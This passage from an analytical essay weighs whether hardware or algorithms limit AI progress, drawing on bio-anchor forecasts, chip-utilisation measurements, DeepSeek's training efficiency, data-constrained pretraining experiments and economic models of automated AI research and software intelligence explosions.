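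The other reply is that evolution is an inefficient way to search. It makes random changes and keeps those that help an animal reproduce, while back-propagation calculates which changes to make. Most of Cotra's evolutionary total also comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems probably contributed little to the design of human reasoning. Researchers should be able to search more efficiently, as Turing expected, but nobody knows how much more. Even a search a billion times as efficient would take 10^32 FLOP, or 200,000 times Grok 4's training compute.

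Comparing a human lifetime with a training run is still fair for some purposes. A language model also starts with a design that other people found, so counting only the lifetime for a person and only the final run for a model treats both the same way. The comparison measures how much computation learning takes once the learning method is known, but not how much it takes to find the method.

### Cotra's anchors and their critics

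Cotra weighted and combined six anchors, including a lifetime and evolution. The table shows her median estimates for four of these anchors, which assume the methods of 2020.

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It is comparable to a person's learning up to age 32 | 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | It takes a network with the brain's processing power, which gets feedback quickly | 10^31 |
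| Genome | It takes a network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
| Evolution | It is comparable to the whole history of nervous systems | 10^41 |

The lifetime figure is ten thousand times the 10^24 FLOP of an actual lifetime, to allow for methods that learn less efficiently than a child. Cotra gave 65% of the weight to three neural network anchors, which differ in how long it takes to tell whether a change to the system helped. She gave 10% to the possibility that every anchor was too low.

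Cotra's model put human-level AI in the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander concluded that this forecast was about twenty years too late, although this could not yet be confirmed because human-level AI had not arrived. Cotra had predicted chip spending and prices fairly well. Alexander thought her main error was assuming that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when Epoch AI later estimated 3 times. A later version of the model, with this and other updated figures, gives 2030.

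The revision supports the anchors less than it may seem to. By the updated figures, compute adjusted for better algorithms grows 10.7-fold a year, so a millionfold error in the compute requirement moves the forecast date by less than six years. The forecast can therefore be about right even if the anchor is badly wrong. The factor of 3 a year also comes from the kind of statistical study that Whitfill criticised.

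Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejected the whole method. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky didn't trust the anchors and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant, just as fitting trends would not have told an engineer in 1900 how to build an aeroplane. Alexander thinks no such change had happened by 2026. Critics reply that reasoning models, which improved without much larger training runs, were such a change. These models did change how developers use compute, but they still rely on large networks that learn from enormous amounts of text, so I would not count them as the new kind of AI Yudkowsky predicted.

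According to *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page that quotes Alexander's account, Yudkowsky thought Moravec was wrong to ignore training, and that the computation needed for training lies somewhere between that of a human childhood and that of evolution. Those are about 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP, respectively. The largest training runs already exceed the lower figure, and no foreseeable machine could reach the higher one.

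Byrnes's estimate in *Foom & Doom 1* is far lower. He guesses that a better learning method could train a human-level system from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. He believes that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, runs one fairly simple learning method that researchers haven't discovered despite decades of work and billions of dollars. If he is right, software is almost the only bottleneck. The brain is good evidence that a better learning method exists, but much weaker evidence that the method is simple or would run efficiently on a graphics card. Byrnes says that his estimate draws on his own opinions about what the brain computes.

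### A child's words and a model's tokens

People learn language from much less text than language models do. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a yearly contest to train language models on realistic amounts of language. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words, which is about 120,000 times as many.

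BabyLM entrants may train their models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. In the first contest, in 2023, the organisers reported that the winning design outscored models trained on trillions of words. The contest's tests mostly cover grammar and basic language understanding. The 2024 winner combined two ways of learning from text: predicting the next word and filling in missing ones. A computer therefore seems able to learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, but training on that amount of text has not yet produced a model that can write software or hold a conversation as well as a 13-year-old.

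Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. A child who took in one megabyte a second for 16 hours a day would have received about 270 terabytes by age 13, several times as much as Llama's training text. Much of this data is repetitive, though, and blind children learn to speak well, so vision can't explain the whole difference.

Children learn language from far fewer words than models do, which is good evidence that models could learn from less data but weak evidence that they could learn with less compute. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 13 years, or 4 × 10^15 for each word the child hears. Llama's training used about 3 × 10^12 per word, less than a thousandth as much. Most of the child's computation goes on other things, such as seeing and moving, but the brain may still learn more from each word partly because it does more computation on it. The 2024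 BabyLM results support this, as entries that used more training compute tended to score higher on the same amount of text. The organisers then limited entrants to ten passes over their text from 2025.

### Which machines were fast enough

By Carlsmith's low figure, the world's fastest supercomputer could have matched the brain's speed by 2002, when Japan's Earth Simulator reached 3.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. By his central figure, it could have done so by 2008, when IBM's Roadrunner passed 10^15, and by his high figure, by 2018. The largest AI data centres now far exceed all three figures. xAI's 200,000 chips, for example, have a combined peak of about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The comparison with the brain therefore strongly supports the running claim for today's largest computers and moderately supports it for the best machines of 2008.

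The human brain gives no evidence that the computers McCarthy had in mind were fast enough for human-level intelligence. A machine that did a million instructions a second was ten million times slower than even the low estimate for the brain. Yudkowsky has gone further than McCarthy and said that a superintelligence could probably write a human-level program for a 286, a processor from 1982. A commenter replied that just looking at every pixel of a video feed would take more operations than a 286 can do. The brain shows how much computation is enough, but less might also be enough, so the comparison can't rule out such a program. Believing that one is possible requires some other evidence.

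The comparison with the brain supports the training claim only if researchers already have the brain's learning method. If they could also supply suitable experience, the chips Meta used for Llama could perform the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime in about 42 hours. Even with Carlsmith's high estimate of the brain's computation, this would take under six months. Without the learning method, researchers would first have to find it, and evolution is the only search known to have succeeded.

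## Measurements of how well today's systems use their chips and data

A developer can waste computing capacity in several ways. Some chips sit idle because they have no job to run. Others run far below their peak speed because they are waiting for data or for other chips. Some run at full speed but do calculations that a better method would not need. Better scheduling puts idle chips to work and better engineering speeds up slow ones, but neither changes the learning method. Only the unnecessary calculations bear directly on the claim that present algorithms waste most of the compute they use.

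Utilisation doesn't measure how many of the calculations are unnecessary. An LSTM could run every chip at full utilisation and still need many times more operations than a transformer to reach the same loss.

A company can also have plenty of idle chips and still be unable to start a job. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) summarises a study of this problem at the Chinese company Alibaba. The idle chips were scattered across many machines, lacked ordinary processors to go with them, were too far apart in the network, or were reserved by other users.

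### How busy the chips are during training

For a training run, utilisation is the useful work divided by the most the chips could have done in the same time:

utilisation = (6 × N × D) / (chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds)

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives all the figures needed to calculate chip utilisation for Beam, a mixture-of-experts model from the AI company Reflection. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Reflection used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days, each with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At peak speed, the chips could have done 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so utilisation over the whole period was about 13%.

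Reflection measured where much of the capacity went. Utilisation was 21% when training ran steadily and 18% on average, because the chips were slow after every restart. Only 77% of the time went into steps that counted towards the finished model. The run was interrupted 103 times, or almost five times a day. A typical restart took about ten minutes, and the chips took another 50 to get back to 95% of their usual speed. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before reaching that speed. Reflection also used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days.

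Even without crashes, chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting. A developer has to divide a big model among many chips, which then exchange results at every step. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a run on 64 chips loses about 10 to 15% to communication. Splitting the model into four consecutive stages loses another 15 to 25%, because the later stages are idle at the start of each batch and the earlier ones at the end. Small software details matter too. In Beam's training, one routine for keeping numbers in a stable range took up so much of each chip that communication had to wait. Switching to a different version of it shortened every step by 10%.

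Other developers report similar figures. Huawei reached 30% on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips, according to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). *EngGPT2* (2026) gives an average of 21% and a peak of 31% for a model trained on Nvidia's older A100 chips. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, found that training jobs on a group of Nvidia's own internal clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35 to 50% that engineers consider healthy.

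The table shows how much each developer would gain from perfect utilisation. The figure for Llama 3.1 405B comes from its 30.8 million chip-hours and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Training | Utilisation | Gain from perfect utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 35% | 2.9 times |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 30% | 3.3 times |
| EngGPT2 | 21% | 4.8 times |
| Nvidia's internal clusters | 20% | 5 times |
| Beam, including interruptions | 13% | 7.8 times |

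These figures are not strictly comparable, because some include interruptions and others may not. Developers can also miscalculate utilisation. Pedersen and colleagues describe a job on 288 chips whose reported utilisation of 54% seemed to make it one of the best in the fleet. Counters built into the chips measured 26%, because the software's formula had overestimated how many operations the model required.

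The possible gain is small. Training compute at the frontier grows four- to fivefold a year, so even the full 7.8-fold gain, which no developer could achieve, equals about a year and a half of that growth. If present systems waste compute by factors of thousands or millions, nearly all of that waste must come from their methods.

### Waiting for memory

Utilisation can be far lower when a finished model generates text. The model can process all the tokens in the user's prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. But it then generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch all the active parameters from memory again.

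*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gives the calculation for one layer with N × K parameters, stored in two bytes each. If the chip handles M conversations at the same time, then

operations = 2 × M × N × K
bytes read = 2 × N × K
operations per byte = M

An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second but can read only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory, so it needs to do roughly 295 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. When it serves only one conversation at a time, it does one operation per byte, and more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

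Batching helps because the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for every conversation in the batch. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Sixteen H100 chips can read that in about 15 milliseconds, so they can write at most 66 tokens a second for a single user. With 32 users, each reading produces 32 tokens, so the same chips can write about 2,100 tokens a second in all.

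But batching has limits. The model keeps a record of the earlier tokens in each conversation, and users can't share these records. According to *PAPI* (2025), the layers whose parameters all users share become limited by arithmetic once a batch exceeds 32 conversations, while attention, which reads the separate records, stays limited by memory at any batch size. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) puts the crossover from memory-limited to arithmetic-limited on one H100 at 25 to 49 conversations, well below the theoretical 295. One likely reason is that small batches give the chip too few calculations to run in parallel, so it can't reach its peak speed even when the data arrives in time. Companies that promise quick answers often have to keep their batches even smaller than this crossover.

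A robot or a self-driving car handles one request at a time, so it can't batch requests. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested this case with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Nvidia's L4, a cheap chip, used about 81% of its memory bandwidth, but an H100 used only 27%. The H100 was therefore faster by much less than its specifications suggest, and memory bandwidth can't be the only limit on speed.

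Better software can use some of the idle arithmetic capacity. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so the large model reads its parameters once for several tokens. Reflection trained a 1.93-billion-parameter model to make these predictions for Beam.

These limits now affect training as well. When a developer trains a model to reason or use tools, the model must write out its attempts before the developer can reward the good ones. Reflection used about 10,500 chips for this stage, with 3.9 to 5.4 chips generating text for each one that adjusted the parameters. Around four-fifths of the chips were therefore generating text, which is the kind of work that memory slows down.

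For a single user, perfect utilisation would in theory be a gain of almost 300 times, but no scheduling could achieve this because the parameters still have to be moved from memory to the arithmetic units. This makes comparing a computer's FLOP/s with the brain's weaker evidence for the running claim. A machine may do arithmetic fast enough for a human-level program but read its memory too slowly to run one copy at human speed.

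### DeepSeek and the export controls

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia made for China after the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips there in October 2022. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, but its links to other chips are less than half as fast. A year after the first restrictions, the United States banned sales of the H800 to China too.

The largest saving came from the mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, and about a tenth of the chip-hours. By the formula above, both developers used about a third of their chips' peak 16-bit speed, so nearly all of the saving came from doing fewer operations rather than from keeping the chips busier.

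DeepSeek's engineers still had to work hard to reach that third. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to experts on different chips, so it depends heavily on the links between chips, which Nvidia had slowed down. The engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines, had chips communicate and compute at the same time, and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. They did most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which halves the data to store and send compared with 16-bit numbers. They also compressed the record of earlier tokens that attention uses, which eases the memory limit on generating text.

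*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a newer model that compresses attention further so that it can handle a million tokens of context. DeepSeek also trained the model to work with 4-bit numbers and switched to Muon, the optimiser that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun.

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers the main training run, the extension to longer texts and the final post-training. DeepSeek stated that it leaves out earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips. The figure is a reasonable estimate of what it would cost to repeat the training once the design, algorithms and data were settled.

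Export controls left DeepSeek with fewer chips than some other developers had, but its results are an unfair test of whether ideas can replace hardware. The controls reduced the speed of the links between chips, not the speed of their arithmetic, and 2,048 H800s had a combined peak of about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the central estimate for a thousand brains. DeepSeek also started from transformers and mixture-of-experts models, which other companies had developed with large amounts of compute. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and if so, some of the computation behind V3 took place on American chips. Finally, people discuss DeepSeek because it succeeded, but many other Chinese developers faced the same controls and didn't produce anything comparable at the time.

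DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. DeepSeek's results are good evidence for the waste claim, since they show a developer could match a leading open model with a tenth of the operations. They are weaker evidence for the marginal claim, because a company that cannot buy more chips has to look for better methods even if more chips would help it more.

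### Ideas that suit the chips

DeepSeek's engineers changed their model to suit the chips they could get. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that the available hardware shapes whole fields of research in the same way. In Hooker's terms, an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it is no better than its rivals but succeeds because it suits the available software and hardware. An idea that suits them badly can look like a failure, and researchers may drop it for years. Hooker expects the problem to get worse as chips become more specialised, because trying unusual methods will become more expensive.

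Nvidia's figures show how specialised its chips have become. In each cycle, one processing unit of an H100 can do 4,096 operations in the circuits that multiply matrices, but only 256 in its general-purpose circuits, although those use more precise numbers. A method that can't be written as matrix multiplication therefore starts with a disadvantage of about sixteen times, however well it learns. Nvidia has also improved the matrix circuits much faster than the general-purpose ones. The matrix circuits' peak speed rose from 125 trillion operations a second on the V100 to 989 trillion on the H100.

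Chips and their software can determine even small design choices. Early versions of Beam had attention units of size 256. When Reflection moved to newer chips, its engineers found that a standard attention program gave incorrect results at that size. They changed the size to 128, which more programs supported, and saw no loss of quality. In developing *Pangu Ultra MoE*, Huawei's engineers simulated how different designs would run on Ascend chips and chose their model partly on that basis.

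*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares four training runs of mixture-of-experts models on 64 chips. When the researchers plotted loss against the number of operations, one model had the lowest loss for much of the range, until another narrowly passed it near 10^22 FLOP. The comparison changed when they divided the operations by each run's utilisation to reflect the chip time used. A developer who pays for chip time will prefer the model with the lowest loss for a given amount of that time, even if another has a lower loss for the same number of operations.

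This makes it harder to separate hardware from software. The transformer beat the LSTM partly because it processes a whole passage at once, as these chips require. A method closer to the brain's, in which few connections are active at any moment, might need far fewer operations and still run slowly on an H100. Researchers are less likely to find such a method, if one exists, with present chips, and they might need different chips to benefit from it. Hooker's argument gives a reason to expect that such methods remain undiscovered, but it cannot show that any particular one would work.

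### More compute than text

A developer that uses its chips perfectly can still get little from them if it runs out of training data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pre-training compute grows fourfold each year. They asked how well a model could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute.

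Kim and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text. With so little text, a developer can use more compute by going through it repeatedly or by training a larger model. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites an earlier finding that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as fresh text. But after too many passes, Kim and colleagues' models began to overfit: they learned accidental details of the training text and got worse at predicting new text. Larger models also overfit. Even with the best number of passes for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

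Kim and colleagues then made two changes, both much older than language models. The first was stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero during training and makes the model less likely to memorise details. The best setting was about 30 times the usual one, and with it, larger models again did better than smaller ones. The second was ensembling, which means training several models separately on the same text and averaging their predictions. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

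To express the gains, they estimated how much more text the standard recipe would need to do as well.

| Method | Data-efficiency gain | How they obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters, stronger weight decay | 2.09 | Trained |
| One model of unlimited size, stronger weight decay | 2.29 | Extrapolated |
| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 | Trained |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 5.17 | Extrapolated |

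The 5.17 figure is the best known, but it depends on two successive extrapolations, first to an unlimited number of models and then to unlimited model size. The 3.75 figure is more reliable, although it still relies on a fitted curve to convert a lower loss into an amount of text.

The gain took far more compute than Chinchilla's recipe would use on the same text. That recipe calls for about 20 tokens per parameter, so 200 million tokens would be used to train a model with 10 million parameters, which takes about 10^16 FLOP. If each of the five large models made 16 passes over the text, as the recipe for ensembles suggests, together they used about 10^20 FLOP, or ten thousand times as much. The finished system can be smaller than the ensemble. Kim and colleagues trained a single model with 300 million parameters to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

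They also tried their methods on an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, which they trained further on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion. However, the single model used the original settings. Changing the batch size alone had raised the score from training on the smaller collection by almost four points, so better settings might have improved the larger run too.

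Three follow-ups in 2026 tried to get more out of a fixed amount of text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each document 32 times. This made training 1.48 times as data-efficient as their earlier recipe for a single model. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting explanations of how one piece leads to the next raised that figure to 1.80. But Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote the extra text, had been trained on trillions of tokens. Some information from that training may have reached the new model, although the researchers give reasons to think this doesn't explain the whole gain.

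In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on only 100 million tokens. They saved a copy of the model after every second pass, trained each new copy partly to imitate the one before, and combined the predictions of up to 128 copies. With 56 passes they matched an ordinary ensemble that had used 256. They report a data-efficiency gain of 12.9, but they measured it against a weaker baseline than the one used for the 5.17, and the ordinary ensemble already reached about 10. Extra compute also helped less and less, with an increase from 256 passes to 960 raising the gain only from about 12 to 12.9.

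Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, examined the formulas that developers might use to plan such training. One of them is

L = E + A / N^α + B / (U × R)^β + P × (R − 1)^δ × (N / U^γ)^κ

N is the number of parameters, U the number of different tokens and R the number of passes. The last term is the penalty for overfitting, which is zero for a single pass, grows with more passes or a larger model, and shrinks with more text. With 100 million tokens and fixed settings for weight decay, the formula predicts that the best achievable loss stops falling between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP. Beyond that point, following the same recipe with more compute produces a worse model. Baron and colleagues adjusted weight decay and the learning rate to the size of each run and added ensembling, after which the loss kept falling.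 The old recipe's best loss was 3.35, at 10^19 FLOP, while theirs reached 3.27 with the same compute and just under 3.20 with ten times as much.

These experiments are the most direct evidence that standard methods can fail to turn extra compute into ability when the data is fixed. The obstacle was partly software, since better settings and an old technique reduced it without any new text. The experiments don't show that a major discovery is missing, or that one would be easy to find. Models trained with the best of these methods still learn far less from 100 million tokens than a child learns from a similar number of words. The BabyLM contest explores this comparison.

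The experiments are also tiny: the models trained from scratch had at most 1.6 billion tokens of web text, and the further training of Llama 3.2 3B used 4 billion, while Beam learned from 23.8 trillion. Kim and colleagues expect their gains to persist with more text, but they extrapolate from only four data sizes. Developers also now use compute for reinforcement learning, as well as for training models to predict text. When Reflection trained Beam this way on tasks such as programming and mathematics, the model wrote more than 100 million attempts in about four weeks. Reflection reports that performance kept improving as it added compute, with no sign of levelling off. If that holds generally, a developer that runs out of text can still improve its models with more chips, at least for tasks where a computer or another model can judge the results.

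### A shortage of chips alongside waste

The obvious objection is that AI companies in 2026 did not act as if they had spare hardware. Alphabet alone spent $91.4 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Pedersen and colleagues. In October 2025 Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors that she expected the company to be short of computing capacity until at least the middle of 2026. That month SK Hynix, which makes the fast memory that AI chips use, said it had already sold its entire output for 2026.

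A company can be short of chips and still waste most of the capacity of those it has. A developer that runs 10,000 chips at 20% of their peak speed gets as much work from them as it would from 2,000 chips at full speed. Buying another 10,000 would double that work, so the developer will buy them if the extra work is worth more than the price. Raising utilisation from 20% to 30% would add as much as buying 5,000 chips and would probably be cheaper, but it takes time and skilled engineers, who have to repeat much of the work for each new model or chip.

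Some capacity also goes unused to keep systems reliable and fast. Reflection left 8 of the 72 chips in each rack out of its main job so that it could replace failed ones quickly, and gave them less urgent work in the meantime. A company that sells access to a model needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so some of them will be mostly idle at night. Chips can also stand idle because something else is scarce. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that the company's main problem was electric power, and that it could end up with chips it had nowhere to plug in.

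Better algorithms may not end a chip shortage either. If a new method cuts the computation needed for each answer by 90%, but customers then ask for twenty times as many answers, a company needs twice as many chips.

The shortage is evidence against the strictest version of the view that software is the bottleneck, in which more chips add nothing until someone has a new idea. Companies would not spend so much on chips that added nothing. But they buy many chips to serve more customers with existing models, and that demand shows only that people want to use those models. To learn whether chips or ideas limit the intelligence of the next model, we would need to know how much it improves when a laboratory gets more chips for training and experiments. The purchase figures don't separate those chips from the rest.

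## Economic models of research, and of a software advance when chips are already plentiful

Economists study how much research depends on chips by imagining a laboratory that gains a huge number of researchers but no more chips, as could happen if AI systems learned to do AI research. If algorithms then improved faster and faster, software could advance a long way without new hardware, whereas if progress soon stalled, it would mean that the search for ideas itself depends on hardware. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) opens with a quoted prediction that millions of automated researchers could compress a decade of progress in algorithms into less time.

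### Researchers and experiments

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson combines researchers and compute in a formula that economists normally apply to labour and machinery:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute and L is research labour. All three equal 1 today. α is the weight on compute, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 / (1 − ρ). The table shows how the pace changes as labour grows, with compute fixed at 1 and equal weight on both inputs.

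| Elasticity | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | 320,000 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, adding researchers can speed up progress only to a limit. Epoch AI has pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and machinery in American manufacturing. If AI research worked the same way, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would speed up software progress only about sixfold.

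The ceiling also depends on the weights, which nobody has measured well. At an elasticity of 0.71, the ceiling is 2.8 if compute has two-thirds of the weight and 316 if compute has a tenth. A laboratory with more chips than its researchers can use well would gain far more from extra researchers than one that is short of chips.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself, using records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by giving each employee much more compute. They therefore fitted

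ln(K / H) = constant + σ × ln(w / r)

where H is the number of employees, w the wage, r the price of compute and σ the elasticity. The fit gave 2.58, which means that when wages rose 10% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose about 28%. On this evidence, researchers and compute are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. If a company's research compute and its training runs both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

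The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't affect the elasticity, but a change in the fraction over time would, especially in the second version, because the assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in the same year OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. That would make research compute nine times training compute instead of a third of it, though the two figures may define research differently.

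In one of the paper's own checks, calculating compute prices differently also lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but this change matters because the pace has a ceiling when the estimate is below 1.

One argument against the first version is that adding the size of training runs to the equation completely changed the elasticity, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. Davidson points out a problem with the second version. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, and algorithmic progress should have slowed if these experiments were the bottleneck. I find this persuasive against an elasticity of zero, but less so against a milder bottleneck. If Gundlach and colleagues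 are right that the biggest gains grow with scale, larger training runs could have kept the measured rate of progress high while the discovery of new ideas slowed.

### How much compute past ideas took

Barnett (2025) took a more direct approach in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then added up the compute for the experiments in the publications that introduced them. The transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine. Eight H100 chips at 40% utilisation could repeat them in under four hours.

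Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Many of these rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so their inventors could check them without training a whole model. But the work could still require many chips at once. The inventors of ZeRO, a method for dividing a training run among many chips, used hardware with the combined peak speed of about 50 H100s.

Barnett found that about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if no project could use more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. He found the same for a limit of eight H100 chips. He concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His figures leave out failed experiments, the earlier research behind each idea and much of the later testing at larger scale, so the full search took more compute than he counted. But researchers with less compute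 might have managed with smaller experiments.

The compute used for experiments is also rising. Among improvements that took a significant number of operations, it grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold. If that continues, a typical improvement in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, which would take eight H100s ten years. Newer ideas may not need this much compute, though, because researchers who have more chips tend to run bigger experiments.

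Barnett's list is hard to reconcile with the view that useful ideas come only from experiments near the frontier, but it doesn't support the view that old computers were sufficient for research. A computer doing a million operations a second would have needed more than a million years to run the transformer experiments.

### Can software progress feed on itself?

Better algorithms let a fixed stock of chips run more AI researchers, who can then look for still better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu describe the process with this equation:

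yearly improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and θ is a constant. F is research effort, which combines labour and compute as in the earlier formula. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the discoveries, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find.

If AI systems already do nearly all the research and algorithms become ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many AI researchers. The effect on progress can be illustrated with made-up values of 0.5 for φ and 0.7 for λ. If the elasticity is above 1, the growth rate of A rises to about 1.6 times its earlier value, and each advance speeds up the next. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and compute has half the weight, the growth rate falls to 71% of its earlier value. If the elasticity is below 1 and a lack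 of compute already prevents research effort from rising, it falls to 32%. With the same returns to research, progress can therefore speed up or slow down depending only on how well labour replaces compute.

An automatically generated summary of Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gives a less favourable version of the middle case. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, doubling the labour raises research effort by only 26%. That cuts the returns to adding AI researchers to about a third, too low for progress to feed on itself. Tadepalli's model of automated research, described earlier, avoids this problem only because, as Tadepalli states, it does not cover shortages of compute for training or experiments.

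Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while automated research could change it by factors of thousands or millions. They measure the effect of more workers, but AI researchers could also become cleverer and think faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because businesses learn to reorganise around whatever is plentiful, and AI systems might reorganise their research in days. AI systems could also stop unpromising experiments early or learn from much smaller ones. If even one of these methods avoids the need for more compute, progress can continue.

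He also argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability. Whitfill and Wu already respond in their second version that better algorithms also make the frontier model more capable, so the number of experiments at the frontier stays the same. The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn what they need from models that fall further behind the best one. They sometimes can, as with Muon, which began in a contest with small models and later helped to train very large ones. But the transformer's disadvantage at very small scale suggests that small models aren't always enough.

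Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite limits on compute, at 10 to 40%. He defines this as an increase in effective training compute of at least 100,000 times in less than a year with no new hardware. If algorithms now improve threefold a year, this requires sustaining more than ten times the present pace for a year. In the table, an elasticity of 0.71 rules this out, while 0.83 allows it only with far more than 100 times today's research labour. Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten times the present pace is implausible. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and his own reasoning about what unlimited talent could do, so it is an informed guess about conditions nobody has observed.

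### An estimate for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the feedback without first determining the elasticity. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up even with no growth in human labour or training compute. In their model, this happens when the product of three quantities is above 1.

The first is the return to research, which they put at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The second is how much research effort rises with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale of general ability based on the method of the Rosetta Stone paper. The third is how much the index rises when algorithms improve. They put this at about 6.5, which means that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

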